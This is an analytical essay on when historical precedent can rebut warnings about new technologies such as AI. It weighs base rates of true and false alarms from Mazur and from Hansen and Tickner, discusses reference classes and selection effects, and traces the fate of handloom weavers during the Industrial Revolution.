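# When historical precedent can rebut warnings about new technology

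## What the two arguments claim

The argument from precedent is that a warning about a new technology deserves less weight because similar warnings proved wrong or because society coped with similar changes. The usual reply, the "this time is different" argument, is that a past case is poor evidence because the new one differs in a way that affects the outcome. People have made both arguments about power looms, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they are making them about artificial intelligence (AI).

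Rikki Schlott (2026) states the first argument plainly in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Schlott grants that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but argues that technology has made lives better in the past, so history is a helpful guide even to a period that feels unprecedented.

A month earlier the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, had warned against this use of history. He wrote that commentators facing uncertainty reach for analogies with stories that end well, though they usually leave the ending unspoken. People who speak of a new fascism or a new arms race, for example, are comparing the present to a movement that lost or a race that governments managed. Tooze fears that the comfort of a known ending hides how new the present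 may be. His main example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, which many people treat as the model for the race to build AI. He rejects the comparison on grounds of political economy, because enormous private fortunes, junk bonds and financial engineering fuel AI. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

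Tooze's point about comfort explains why people like an analogy, but leaves open whether it is accurate. Fascism did lose, even if people find that comforting. The remark about the stock market is a better kind of argument because it links a difference between the cases to the outcome. If people came through an earlier danger partly because a government was free to stop, that case is weaker evidence about a technology that is harder to stop because a whole economy is heavily invested in it.

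Anyone who says that this time is different must identify the difference and show how it supports their conclusion. Compact's *the ai apocalypse is already here*, a magazine essay of July 2026, argues that generative AI differs in breadth, because earlier innovations made material processes more efficient in some discrete domain, while generative AI reaches much further. This oversimplifies the history. Steam and electricity spread through most industries, and the printing press mattered for what people read rather than for making a material process more efficient. There may well be a real difference similar to this one, but a critic would have to state it more exactly and show what follows from it.

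### Three forms of the argument from precedent

People who argue from precedent often switch between three different claims. The simplest is that people once feared one particular thing, such as coffee, and it turned out to be fine. To rebut a new warning this way, a speaker has to show that the new case resembles the old one in whatever made the old warning fail, but few try to.

A stronger claim is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a group of past cases. Niall Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a column on an Irish technology site, claims that an unnecessary and overblown existential panic comes with any new technology, which puts the rate close to 100%. He recalls 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that the monster might soon be in control. A claim like this needs a count of past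 warnings, including those that came true.

In the remaining form, the speaker identifies an adaptation mechanism, the process that limited the harm in a past case (such as the growth of new jobs or the passing of a law), and claims that it still operates. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, uses this form against the Marxist prediction that the owners of machines would keep the gains for themselves. It argues that they could not, because their rivals installed the same machines and competition forced all of them to cut prices. Median wages rose at least 15- to 20-fold.

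This form of the argument is the most useful one to debate because an opponent can check each step. Perhaps competition alone brought about the nineteenth-century improvements, or perhaps unions and factory laws contributed. The firms that matter now may also face less competition. The mechanism must also act on the harm in question, and quickly enough to help the people exposed to it. Competition that lowers the price of cloth does not by itself remove a poison from the air, and it can favor the more dangerous product if the safer one costs more.

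Much writing that appeals to history lists inventions, benefits or winners rather than past warnings. A Washington Times (2026) column asks whether new technology will leave everyone better off and answers with a list of inventions people kept, from farming through iron, ships and weapons to movable type. The Economist's *Pessimism v progress* argues that history on the whole supports optimism because of what technology has done about child mortality and hunger, even though the planet is warming and antibiotic resistance is spreading. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* records who won. Its first case is Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice who in the early 1470s urged the Doge to act against the printing press, complaining that printers were flooding the market with erotic writing so cheap that anyone could buy it. Printing survived, but he was hardly wrong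 about what printers would sell.

So a technology can be well worth having even if the people who warned about it were right about its effects. The blogger algon33 uses this as a general reply to the argument from precedent, saying that machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses did breed revolution, and books did reduce the habit of memorising epic poems. algon33 also thinks that the benefits outweighed these effects and that the warnings exaggerated them. Some of the examples come without evidence, such as the claim that television "did destroy" people's ability to read complex works, though the example of the textile workers is reasonably solid. The reply is a problem for the argument from precedent because technology can have a long record of benefits even if many of the warnings about it were accurate.

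### The dispute over coffee

In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized the single-example form. He had seen a social media thread about old fears of coffee, whose author concluded that fears of AI were equally unfounded.

Alexander first points out that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asks why AI should be like coffee rather than like those. He then looks for a principle that could rescue the argument. One possible principle is that most technologies do not go wrong, but the people who make the argument also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Another is that the world has never ended, so prophets of doom have a terrible record. But the prophets of overpopulation and global cooling expected many deaths, not everyone's, and prophecies of mass death have sometimes come true; he lists the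 Black Plague, the Second World War and AIDS. One reader knew someone who would object that nobody predicted these far enough ahead for them to count. Coffee fits neither principle. Without a principle, Alexander says, the reasoning is no better than concluding that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly believed that halibut were not fish.

He then notices that he has accepted the same reasoning from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI could be very dangerous, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had considered this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is impossible. Put less kindly, it reverses the coffee argument by reasoning that experts wrongly called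 one thing impossible, so they may be wrong about another.

Both stories show that confident people can be mistaken. This refutes only someone who claims absolute certainty, and hardly anyone does. A person who expects to lose the lottery has no reason to reconsider after hearing about a winner. Alexander also sees an underlying disagreement about whether even a 1 per cent chance of disaster should alarm people if the disaster is big enough, but he does not try to settle it.

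The best defence of the coffee story is that people tell it as a reminder, not as proof. The listener already knows of many panics that came to nothing, such as those over marijuana or violent video games, and one vivid case brings the rest to mind. Jason Feifer (2018), writing in the *Washington Post*, gives a reason to think people need reminding. He says they tend to assume that whatever looks different is different, so when the young text instead of telephoning, their elders conclude that communication is lost. Feifer also quotes a nineteenth-century complaint in *Scientific American* that chess took time away from "nobler acquirements". If people do tend towards alarm in this way, a listener who worries a little less after hearing such stories is correcting an error.

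Readers who replied on Astral Codex Ten offered two refinements. One suggested that people actually follow a rule about motive, that most threats somebody stands to gain from promoting do not materialise. That rule is sensible for dealing with salesmen, but people who sell a technology also gain when the public is calm, so it can count against reassurance as easily as against warning. Another reader discussed a complaint about the manners of the young that is often attributed to Plato. If old people make the same complaint in every century, it is not evidence about the young, and a listener needs measurements instead. This is a good reason to disregard the complaint, but not to conclude that it is false, because manners might still be getting worse. Others in the discussion pointed out that the quotation is fake, and that a single quotation would not show that people have always complained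 this way.

Alexander replies to the reminder defence that listeners also remember dangers people worried too little about, such as tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and al-Qaeda. He can answer the claim that people are biased towards alarm by pointing to an opposite bias towards ignoring whatever is frightening to think about or expensive to fix. To know which bias to correct for, one would have to know whether needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. He thinks making that comparison is somewhere between undone and impossible in principle, and he concedes that insisting on it would rule out most public argument. People have attempted such counts, but he is right that the defence depends on how representative the listener's remembered cases are.

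### Fair samples and reference classes

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases people see or cite are not typical of all cases. Suppose nine out of ten past warnings were false in one world, and only one out of ten was false in another. A warning drawn at random is nine times as likely to be false in the first world as in the second, so a single random case is evidence about which world one lives in. But if a speaker searches through fifty warnings for a false one, the search is practically certain to succeed in the first world and succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time in the second (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Because the speaker could almost always find an example like the coffee story in either world, hearing it teaches the listener almost nothing about how often warnings are false.

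Alexander reaches the same result without numbers. He argues that if someone goes looking for points in Russia's favour and reports that it has good tanks, this should barely change anyone's forecast of a war, since any serious army is better at something. He adds that even a historical case chosen without bias would count for little beside the direct evidence about whether AI is dangerous, which seems right for one case but less clearly right for a hundred.

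The examples people have available were often gathered by searching for them. Quillette's *the fallacy of techno optimism* (2019) describes the podcast *Pessimists Archive*, whose episodes catalogue unjustified fears, such as that the telephone would degrade social life, that the bicycle caused various illnesses, and that novels would corrupt the young. The psychologist Steven Pinker has recommended the podcast as a source of historical perspective on panics about technology. It is good evidence that groundless fears were common, but it can't show what share of fears were groundless, because its makers left out the well-founded ones. A catalogue of ignored dangers would have the same fault. No search could balance the sample for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct warning of it.

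Even with a complete and honest record, someone has to choose which past cases to compare with the new one. Those cases are its reference class. Judging a case by the record of similar cases is called taking the outside view, and judging it by its own details is called taking the inside view. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated the difference with a textbook he worked on with colleagues. Based on its own progress, the team expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that around 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

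The outside view did well there because everybody agreed on what counted as a similar team, but people often disagree about which cases are similar. In *The Logic of Chance*, the Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people and helped nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both rates are correct, and a doctor could reasonably apply either to an English patient with tuberculosis, but they lead to opposite advice. Counting how English people with tuberculosis fared in Madeira would settle the question, if enough of them had lived there.

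AI raises the same difficulty, and no such count is available. One reader on Astral Codex Ten grouped everyday worries about AI, such as those over jobs or misinformation, with the panics of prominent people who understood little of what they feared. The reader put the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in a different class because all three are leading AI researchers. Their warnings seemed closer to the alarm of Manhattan Project scientists that nuclear weapons might end in human extinction. The choice of class decides much of the argument, and philosophers have tried to say what makes one choice better than another.

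### False alarms, missed warnings and averted harms

When a predicted harm does not occur, the warning may have been a false alarm, meaning that the harm would not have happened even if nobody had acted. Or the warning may have helped to produce an averted harm, one that did not happen, or stayed small, because people acted on the warning. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards because nobody observed what would have happened if everyone had done nothing. A missed warning, a correct one that people did not act on in time, is easier to recognise because the damage is visible.

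Mistaking averted harms for false alarms can distort a base rate. If four of ten hypothetical warnings were false alarms, three were followed by disaster and three led people to avert the harm, then six were right, but someone who counts only disasters will report three. One of Alexander's readers thought this confusion was common, noting that people who deny climate change cite the ozone layer and the year 2000 computer bug as things experts warned about that never happened. Another suggested that people remember stories in which experts humiliate themselves better than stories in which experts foresee trouble and prevent it. Using an averted harm to dismiss a new warning is also somewhat self-defeating, since people avoided the earlier harm by heeding a warning.

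Each of these labels applies to a particular harm, not to a technology as a whole. For example, a warning that coffee damages health and a warning that it threatens monarchies would get different labels. Alexander notes at the end of his essay that kings and queens had feared coffee houses would breed revolution, and that organising in them contributed to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

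### Precedent on the side of the warning

Precedent can also support warnings. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff named their 2009 history of financial crises *This Time Is Different* after what they saw as a delusion. Using records from sixty-six countries over eight centuries, they found that before crises, investors and officials had repeatedly explained why the old rules no longer applied. These investors and officials said that they were cleverer now or had learned from earlier mistakes, and that crises happened to other people in other countries. In finance, people who cite precedent are usually warning others who complacently insist that this time is different. This use of precedent also requires a fair sample, so anyone who uses past crashes to judge a new boom needs to know about the booms that ended without a crash.

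In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) also uses precedent to support alarm, but he compares forecasters instead of technologies. He argues that critics who called AI a con or a bubble have been wrong for more than a decade, while a small group with much stranger views has repeatedly been right, so people should listen when that group expects a catastrophe. This is reasonable as an outside view, and it does not depend on AI resembling coffee or the bomb. The weak point is the step from predicting AI's progress to predicting its effects. The failed predictions he mentions were that AI would stop improving and that the money would run out. Somebody who foresaw how capable AI would become deserves to be heard on what it will do to people, but does not yet have a record on that question.

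The cases that follow, from handloom weavers to AI, were chosen to include successes and failures of both arguments, so the share of cases in which each argument is right does not show how often it is right in general.

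## How often past warnings about technology were right

Few people have tried to count how many past warnings about technology came true. The most useful attempt is Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, re-examined 31 warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 true and 13 false.

Mazur took the warnings from a collection of public controversies that another researcher, Edward Lawless, published in 1977. The collection held more than 40 cases, according to the summary of Mazur's research grant on Grantome, a grant database. Mazur's cases include DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, fluoride in drinking water, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. Lawless could not have known how most of these cases would be judged thirty years later, so he could hardly have chosen them to favour one side.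 Mazur wanted old cases because later research had changed scientists' minds about many of them.

Mazur counted a warning as true if the hazard was real, even if people heeded the warning in time to prevent harm. This avoids mistaking averted harms for false alarms. He expected critics to object that experts never stop disagreeing and that any verdict is therefore political. He thought that scientists do reach agreement on a wide range of alleged hazards, given enough time.

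A false alarm in this sense may still have been a reasonable warning. In an earlier article, *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (1996), Mazur described the American campaign to add fluoride to drinking water. By 1951 the main medical and dental associations had endorsed it, although the evidence of safety was little more than crude comparisons of towns with different natural levels of fluoride. Mazur thought regulators would reject the same proposal today on the same data. Better evidence of safety came later. The respectable scientists who had urged caution were reasonable to do so, though popular accounts portray the opponents as cranks.

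### Early signs that a warning is true

Mazur then looked for early signs that separated true warnings from false ones. The clearest was the source: warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health threats. The amount of publicity didn't predict whether a warning was true, so heavy news coverage is not a reason to believe a warning or to dismiss it.

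By "source", Mazur means the route by which a warning reached the public, which is different from the speaker's reputation. Linus Pauling was an outstanding chemist, but when he wrote in 1958 that each series of bomb tests might cause 100,000 deaths, he was campaigning against the tests. The same distinction matters for AI researchers who issue warnings in interviews and open letters.

These signs can be wrong about an important warning. J. W. Anderson's review of *True Warnings and False Alarms* in *Resources* discusses Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that warned about DDT and other pesticides. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers remembered two recent alarms, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Both of Mazur's signs counted against her warning, but DDT did harm wildlife.

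Thirty-one cases are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample of all warnings, 18 out of 31 would be compatible with an actual share of about 41 to 74 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The sample is not random, because Lawless collected warnings that had become public controversies. A reviewer for *Choice* noted that nobody had done a comparable study of warnings that drew no hype, went unheeded and later proved true. Including such warnings would raise the share that proved true, while including forgotten false alarms would lower it.

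### A worked example

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Doctors use it to interpret diagnostic tests. Greiner (2023) compares regulators' mistakes to those of such tests in *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive*, a talk from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. In this section, the source of a warning plays the role of the test.

The figures by source below are illustrative, not Mazur's own counts. They fit his totals and his finding that warnings from ordinary research were true more than twice as often.

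| Source of the warning | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research at a recognised institution | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| Officials or citizen advocates | 6 | 10 | 37.5% |
| All warnings | 18 | 13 | 58% |

Someone who relies on Mazur's sample would give a new warning a 58 per cent chance of being true before learning its source, or odds of 18 to 13 (about 1.4 to 1). In the table, 12 of the 18 true warnings came from ordinary research (67 per cent), but only 3 of the 13 false ones did (23 per cent), so a true warning was about 2.9 times as likely as a false one to come from ordinary research. Multiplying the starting odds by 2.9 gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance that a warning from ordinary research is true. For a warning from an official or an advocate, the multiplier is about 0.43, and the chance falls to 37.5 per cent.

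The table already gives those two percentages, so the calculation becomes useful only when someone starts from a different rate. Suppose a sceptic thinks that one warning in ten is true (odds of 1 to 9). If the sceptic accepts the same multipliers, a warning from ordinary research has a 24 per cent chance of being true, and one from an official or advocate has a chance of about 5 per cent. The sceptic could therefore agree with Mazur about how much the source matters and still disagree about whether to worry.

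The multiplier is uncertain. If later research overturned two of the twelve true warnings from ordinary research, the share of such warnings counted as true would drop from 80 to 67 per cent. Mazur also found the pattern by searching the same cases he used to measure it, so it may be weaker in new cases.

### Eighty-eight alleged cases of needless regulation

Under the precautionary principle, regulators should act against a serious possible harm before the proof is complete. Critics say it produces many false positives, meaning regulations against risks that turn out not to exist. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked the critics' examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They found 88 alleged cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks.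 They compared each with reviews by international bodies or, if there were none, with national reviews and journal articles.

A case counted as a false positive if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. The list of cases divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
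|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The nitrites case shows why Hansen and Tickner did not simply sort warnings into true and false. Nitrites can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978, rather than ban nitrites, American regulators required bacon producers to use less of them and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction that forms the cancer-causing chemicals.

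Saccharin is the simplest of the four false positives. The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that causes cancer in rats does not appear to operate in humans. Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill pests and bacteria, also met resistance that later evidence did not support. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and they approved no further uses until the 1980s. By then the World Health Organization had reviewed the evidence and found irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner classify irradiation as a false positive only for consumers, because they did not find similar evidence of safety for workers.

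The two remaining cases have little to do with warnings about technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to devastate the harvest again. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40–50 million people. Scientists believed that a new flu strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this.

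About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The rate was one case per 100,000–200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one per million unvaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme. The federal government had spent over $100 million on it, and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which probably cost the federal government about another $100 million.

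Vaccination cannot explain why the pandemic never came, since most Americans were not vaccinated and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The warning was a false alarm, but acting on it may still have been sensible. The 1968 flu pandemic killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a similar financial loss, the planned $135 million would have been worth spending if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent. That threshold would be higher if the vaccine were less effective or if its side effects were counted.

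### What four out of 88 means

Hansen and Tickner's figures do not support their broad conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that regulators ignored. They began with 88 cases that critics had already called needless, so their count of four shows only how many of those accusations met a strict test. For 28 of the 88, the cited source is *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a catalogue by the American Council on Science and Health, which campaigns against what it considers health scares. The catalogue's entries include the cranberry scare, DDT, hair dyes and Love Canal, a toxic waste site in upstate New York. The ignored dangers came mostly from case studies that the European Environment Agency had collected as examples of ignored dangers, so neither collection is a fair sample of warnings.

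The definition also makes false positives hard to find because it excludes every false alarm that did not lead to regulation, including the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no such link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. But vaccination rates in Britain fell, so an alarm can change what people do even if regulators don't act on it. If all 11 alarms without regulation were false, real risks would make up 28 of the 43 cases with a clear verdict, or 65 per cent, compared with 88 per cent when counting only the four official false positives. The lower figure is close to Mazur's 58 per cent, though this may be a coincidence, since the samples differ so much.

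Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputed what Hansen and Tickner's original study counted as a real risk. He objected that the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as known causes. He argued that, by such criteria, even a nonexistent risk could count as real. The published list gives some support to this complaint, because it classifies monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators regard as safe, as a real risk alongside passive smoking and lung cancer.

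Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. They made it easier for a case to count as real than as false, which helps explain why they found so few false positives. It is still sensible to demand high confidence before calling a warning false when scientists have studied the hazard only briefly, since a cancer may take decades to appear.

Later evidence has already weakened one of their verdicts, that the cancer risk from mobile phones was unresolved. In a 2024 review for the World Health Organization, Ken Karipidis and colleagues found no link between mobile phone use and brain cancer. The case still might not count as a fifth false positive, because most governments had not restricted phones over cancer concerns.

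### The case against the warnings

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached almost the opposite conclusion from many of the same cases. For *But Is It True?* (1995), he and a group of students, none of them scientists, read the research behind dozens of environmental and health scares and found almost none as serious as campaigners had claimed. He wanted regulators to act on the probability of harm instead of the possibility, and to concentrate on strong causes with obvious effects, such as smoking.

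Wildavsky found that acid rain posed no significant danger except in a few places such as high-altitude forests, according to the historian Alan Brinkley's summary in The New Republic's *Balance in the Earth*. Hansen and Tickner call acid rain a real risk because it damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, and they cite a federal assessment that the damage might spread if pollution did not fall. The two sides largely agree about what had happened to the trees, but they disagree about whether a warning is right if some harm exists or only if the harm is as large as people feared.

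Wildavsky concluded that banning DDT did more harm than good, and Mazur credits the chemical with saving millions of lives by controlling malaria. These are arguments against the ban, but they do not show that Carson was wrong about wildlife, so they are not a reason to count her true warning as a false alarm.

Some of Wildavsky's other conclusions have held up poorly. He was wrong to find no credible evidence for fears of global warming. He accepted that unrestrained growth in the chemicals blamed for ozone loss was unwise, but doubted that the loss was global or would do much harm. By 2004 scientists broadly agreed that these chemicals destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. His scepticism about saccharin has held up better. Brinkley also complained that Wildavsky had chosen his cases selectively, leaving out air and water pollution, where the dangers were beyond dispute. Wildavsky's book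 therefore cannot provide a base rate either.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offer an explanation of how false alarms spread. They start from the finding that people judge an event more likely if they can easily recall an example. After a striking event, some people express alarm. Others believe them because they lack better information, or keep quiet about their doubts for fear of disapproval. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable. Kuran and Sunstein blame this process for costly overreactions to Love Canal, to Alar (a chemical that growers used on apples) and to the crash of TWA Flight 800.

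Kuran and Sunstein's account fits Mazur's finding that warnings were less reliable when the news was already full of other scares. But the same process can spread a correct warning, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Their three cases were chosen to illustrate the process, so they do not show how often it misleads people.

Sunstein has better evidence, from experiments, that people respond poorly to frightening risks. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, 2011) asked people how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in water. When the description was vivid, the answers did not change even if the risk was ten times as large. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock as to accept a certain one. People who ignore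 probability will overreact to small risks, but they may also do too little about large ones. The experiments do not show whether the warnings were true.

### Dangers outside the counts

Both counts consist mostly of health and environmental hazards of ordinary size, and neither includes a catastrophe that destroyed a civilisation. The warning about nuclear weapons tests in Mazur's sample concerns fallout, not nuclear war. The broadest dangers on Hansen and Tickner's list are global warming and ozone depletion, both of which they classify as real.

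A small sample of past warnings that includes no correctly predicted catastrophe is weak evidence that the next warning of one is false. If one warning in fifty correctly predicted a catastrophe, a random sample of 31 warnings would still include none of those about 53 per cent of the time (0.98³¹).

Mazur's evidence about sources may not carry over to these dangers either. Researchers could study DDT or saccharin by examining animals and people already exposed to it, but even careful research cannot provide that kind of evidence about a technology that nobody has built yet.

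In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that precaution against every risk would rule out every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. But he thinks it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster.

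## Handloom weavers and telephone operators: what adaptation meant for workers

The best-known success of the argument from precedent concerns jobs. Many people in Britain after 1800 feared that machines would put large numbers of workers permanently out of work, but that did not happen. It also did not happen when American telephone companies replaced most of their local operators with automatic switches between the world wars. Economists have traced what became of the workers in both cases and found that later generations did much better than the people who held the jobs when the machines arrived.

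*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) gives the optimistic account. The fear that machines would take people's work was older than the factories. In 1772 the writer Thomas Mortimer wished never to see machines such as sawmills, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race". Five years earlier, the economist James Steuart had expected machines to cause unemployment only where employers introduced them very suddenly, and he expected it to be temporary.

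The Luddites, who broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816, have become a symbol of the fear that machines will replace workers, but their aims varied by region. In Nottingham, where the riots began, workers mainly objected to low wages and working practices. In Lancashire, the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a dispute with employers. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, clearly did try to slow mechanisation. Mokyr and colleagues think that later writers greatly exaggerated the role of job losses to machines in these protests. They add that working-class leaders complained about long factory hours, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of work. This is a fair point about total employment, but the people working long hours in factories were often not the people whose trades were disappearing.

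### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first shared the optimistic view. He thought that an employer who needed fewer people to make stockings would use the money saved to hire them for other work, because people's desire for goods other than food has no limit. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew this opinion in a new chapter for the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

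He explained his reasons with an example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 pays workers for a year. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. The next year he pays the same wages, but half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. The capitalist is as rich as before and again takes £2,000 for himself. But he now has only £5,500 to hire workers, down from £13,000 a year earlier. If the machine lets this smaller workforce earn him his usual £2,000, he has no reason to mind that total output has halved.

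An employer can therefore gain from a machine that makes workers poorer. Workers believed that machinery often harmed them, and Ricardo concluded that this belief was "not founded on prejudice and error". He still did not want governments to discourage machines, because the owners would then take their money abroad. He admitted that his example was artificial, because real inventions arrive gradually and employers pay for them largely out of new savings. The economist Nassau Senior accepted the example in his *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), but treated it as one of only two exceptions to the rule that machinery does not lower general wages.

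Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suspect that events persuaded Ricardo more than theory did. In 1817 he had rejected a similar argument from another economist, John Barton. From 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, which heard overwhelming evidence that many workers could not earn a living. In August 1819, soldiers broke up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, many of them angry about the condition of handloom weavers. Nobody has found a record of the moment he changed his mind, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

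### How new work appeared

The usual explanation for why mass unemployment did not follow treats a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the people who did them lose work. But the machine makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and the industry needs more people for the tasks that remain. Somebody also has to repair the machines, supervise the factory and keep its accounts. In time, new products create kinds of work that nobody foresaw.

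Mokyr and colleagues consider the new products more important than the jobs around the machines. The children of displaced weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators, which economists of the time could not have predicted. Adaptation also depended on the limits of the machines, which replaced strength and dexterity but could not read, compare or make quick decisions.

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, it took 300. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand, so many former spinners became handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment. By some accounts, it paid 40 shillings for a four-day week in its best years, between 1780 and 1800.

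Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but made no further attempts to stop them. According to the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, many economists concluded that machinery would be just as painless everywhere else. This argument from precedent failed within about a generation. Spinners had found work because cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers. When weaving was mechanised, the weavers could not move into spinning, because factory owners had already mechanised it. Anyone who had asked why the spinners found work could have noticed this difference.

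### What happened to the weavers

The best figures for weavers' wages come from the statistician George Henry Wood, who compiled them in 1910. They are in old pence (d), 240 to the pound.

| Year | Handloom weaver's weekly wage | Handloom weavers | Power-loom workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240d | 184,000 | Few |
| 1820 | 99d | 240,000 | 11,000 |
| 1830–31 | 75d | 240,000 | 56,000 |

Workers in cotton factories earned 121d a week in 1806 and 124d in 1820. Handloom weavers therefore went from earning about twice as much as factory workers to about a fifth less. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income could buy. Averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, the amount fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. The weavers were asking Parliament for help and had a motive to exaggerate, but the Hammonds found similar reports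 from people with no sympathy for the weavers.

Overcrowding probably pushed handloom weavers' wages down first, and power looms then made a recovery impossible. The boom that rescued the spinners had drawn thousands of families into weaving, and the number of handloom weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's May 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, attributes the collapse in wages to the spread of power looms between 1800 and 1820. But the rates that merchants in Bolton paid for weaving muslin began to fall around 1800, before factories used power looms on any scale, and in 1820 there were still more than twenty handloom weavers for every power-loom worker. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much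 as a weaver at home.

Many weavers stayed in the trade for decades. The historian E. P. Thompson emphasised that at home they chose their own hours and worked alongside their families, which they could not have done in a factory. They also had few alternatives, because before the 1820s the cotton factories grew too slowly to employ many of them and Lancashire had no other booming industry. The number of handloom weavers fell to 40,000 by 1850 and 3,000 by 1862. Over the same period cotton factories took on far more people than the weavers had ever numbered, and employed 452,000 by 1862.

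Britain as a whole avoided mass unemployment, but average real wages (wages adjusted for prices) barely rose until at least the 1810s and perhaps the 1830s. Historians largely agree about what employers paid but disagree about prices, especially of bread, so their estimates of the rise in real wages between 1815 and 1851 range from 21 to 51 per cent. The weavers lost heavily whichever estimate is right.

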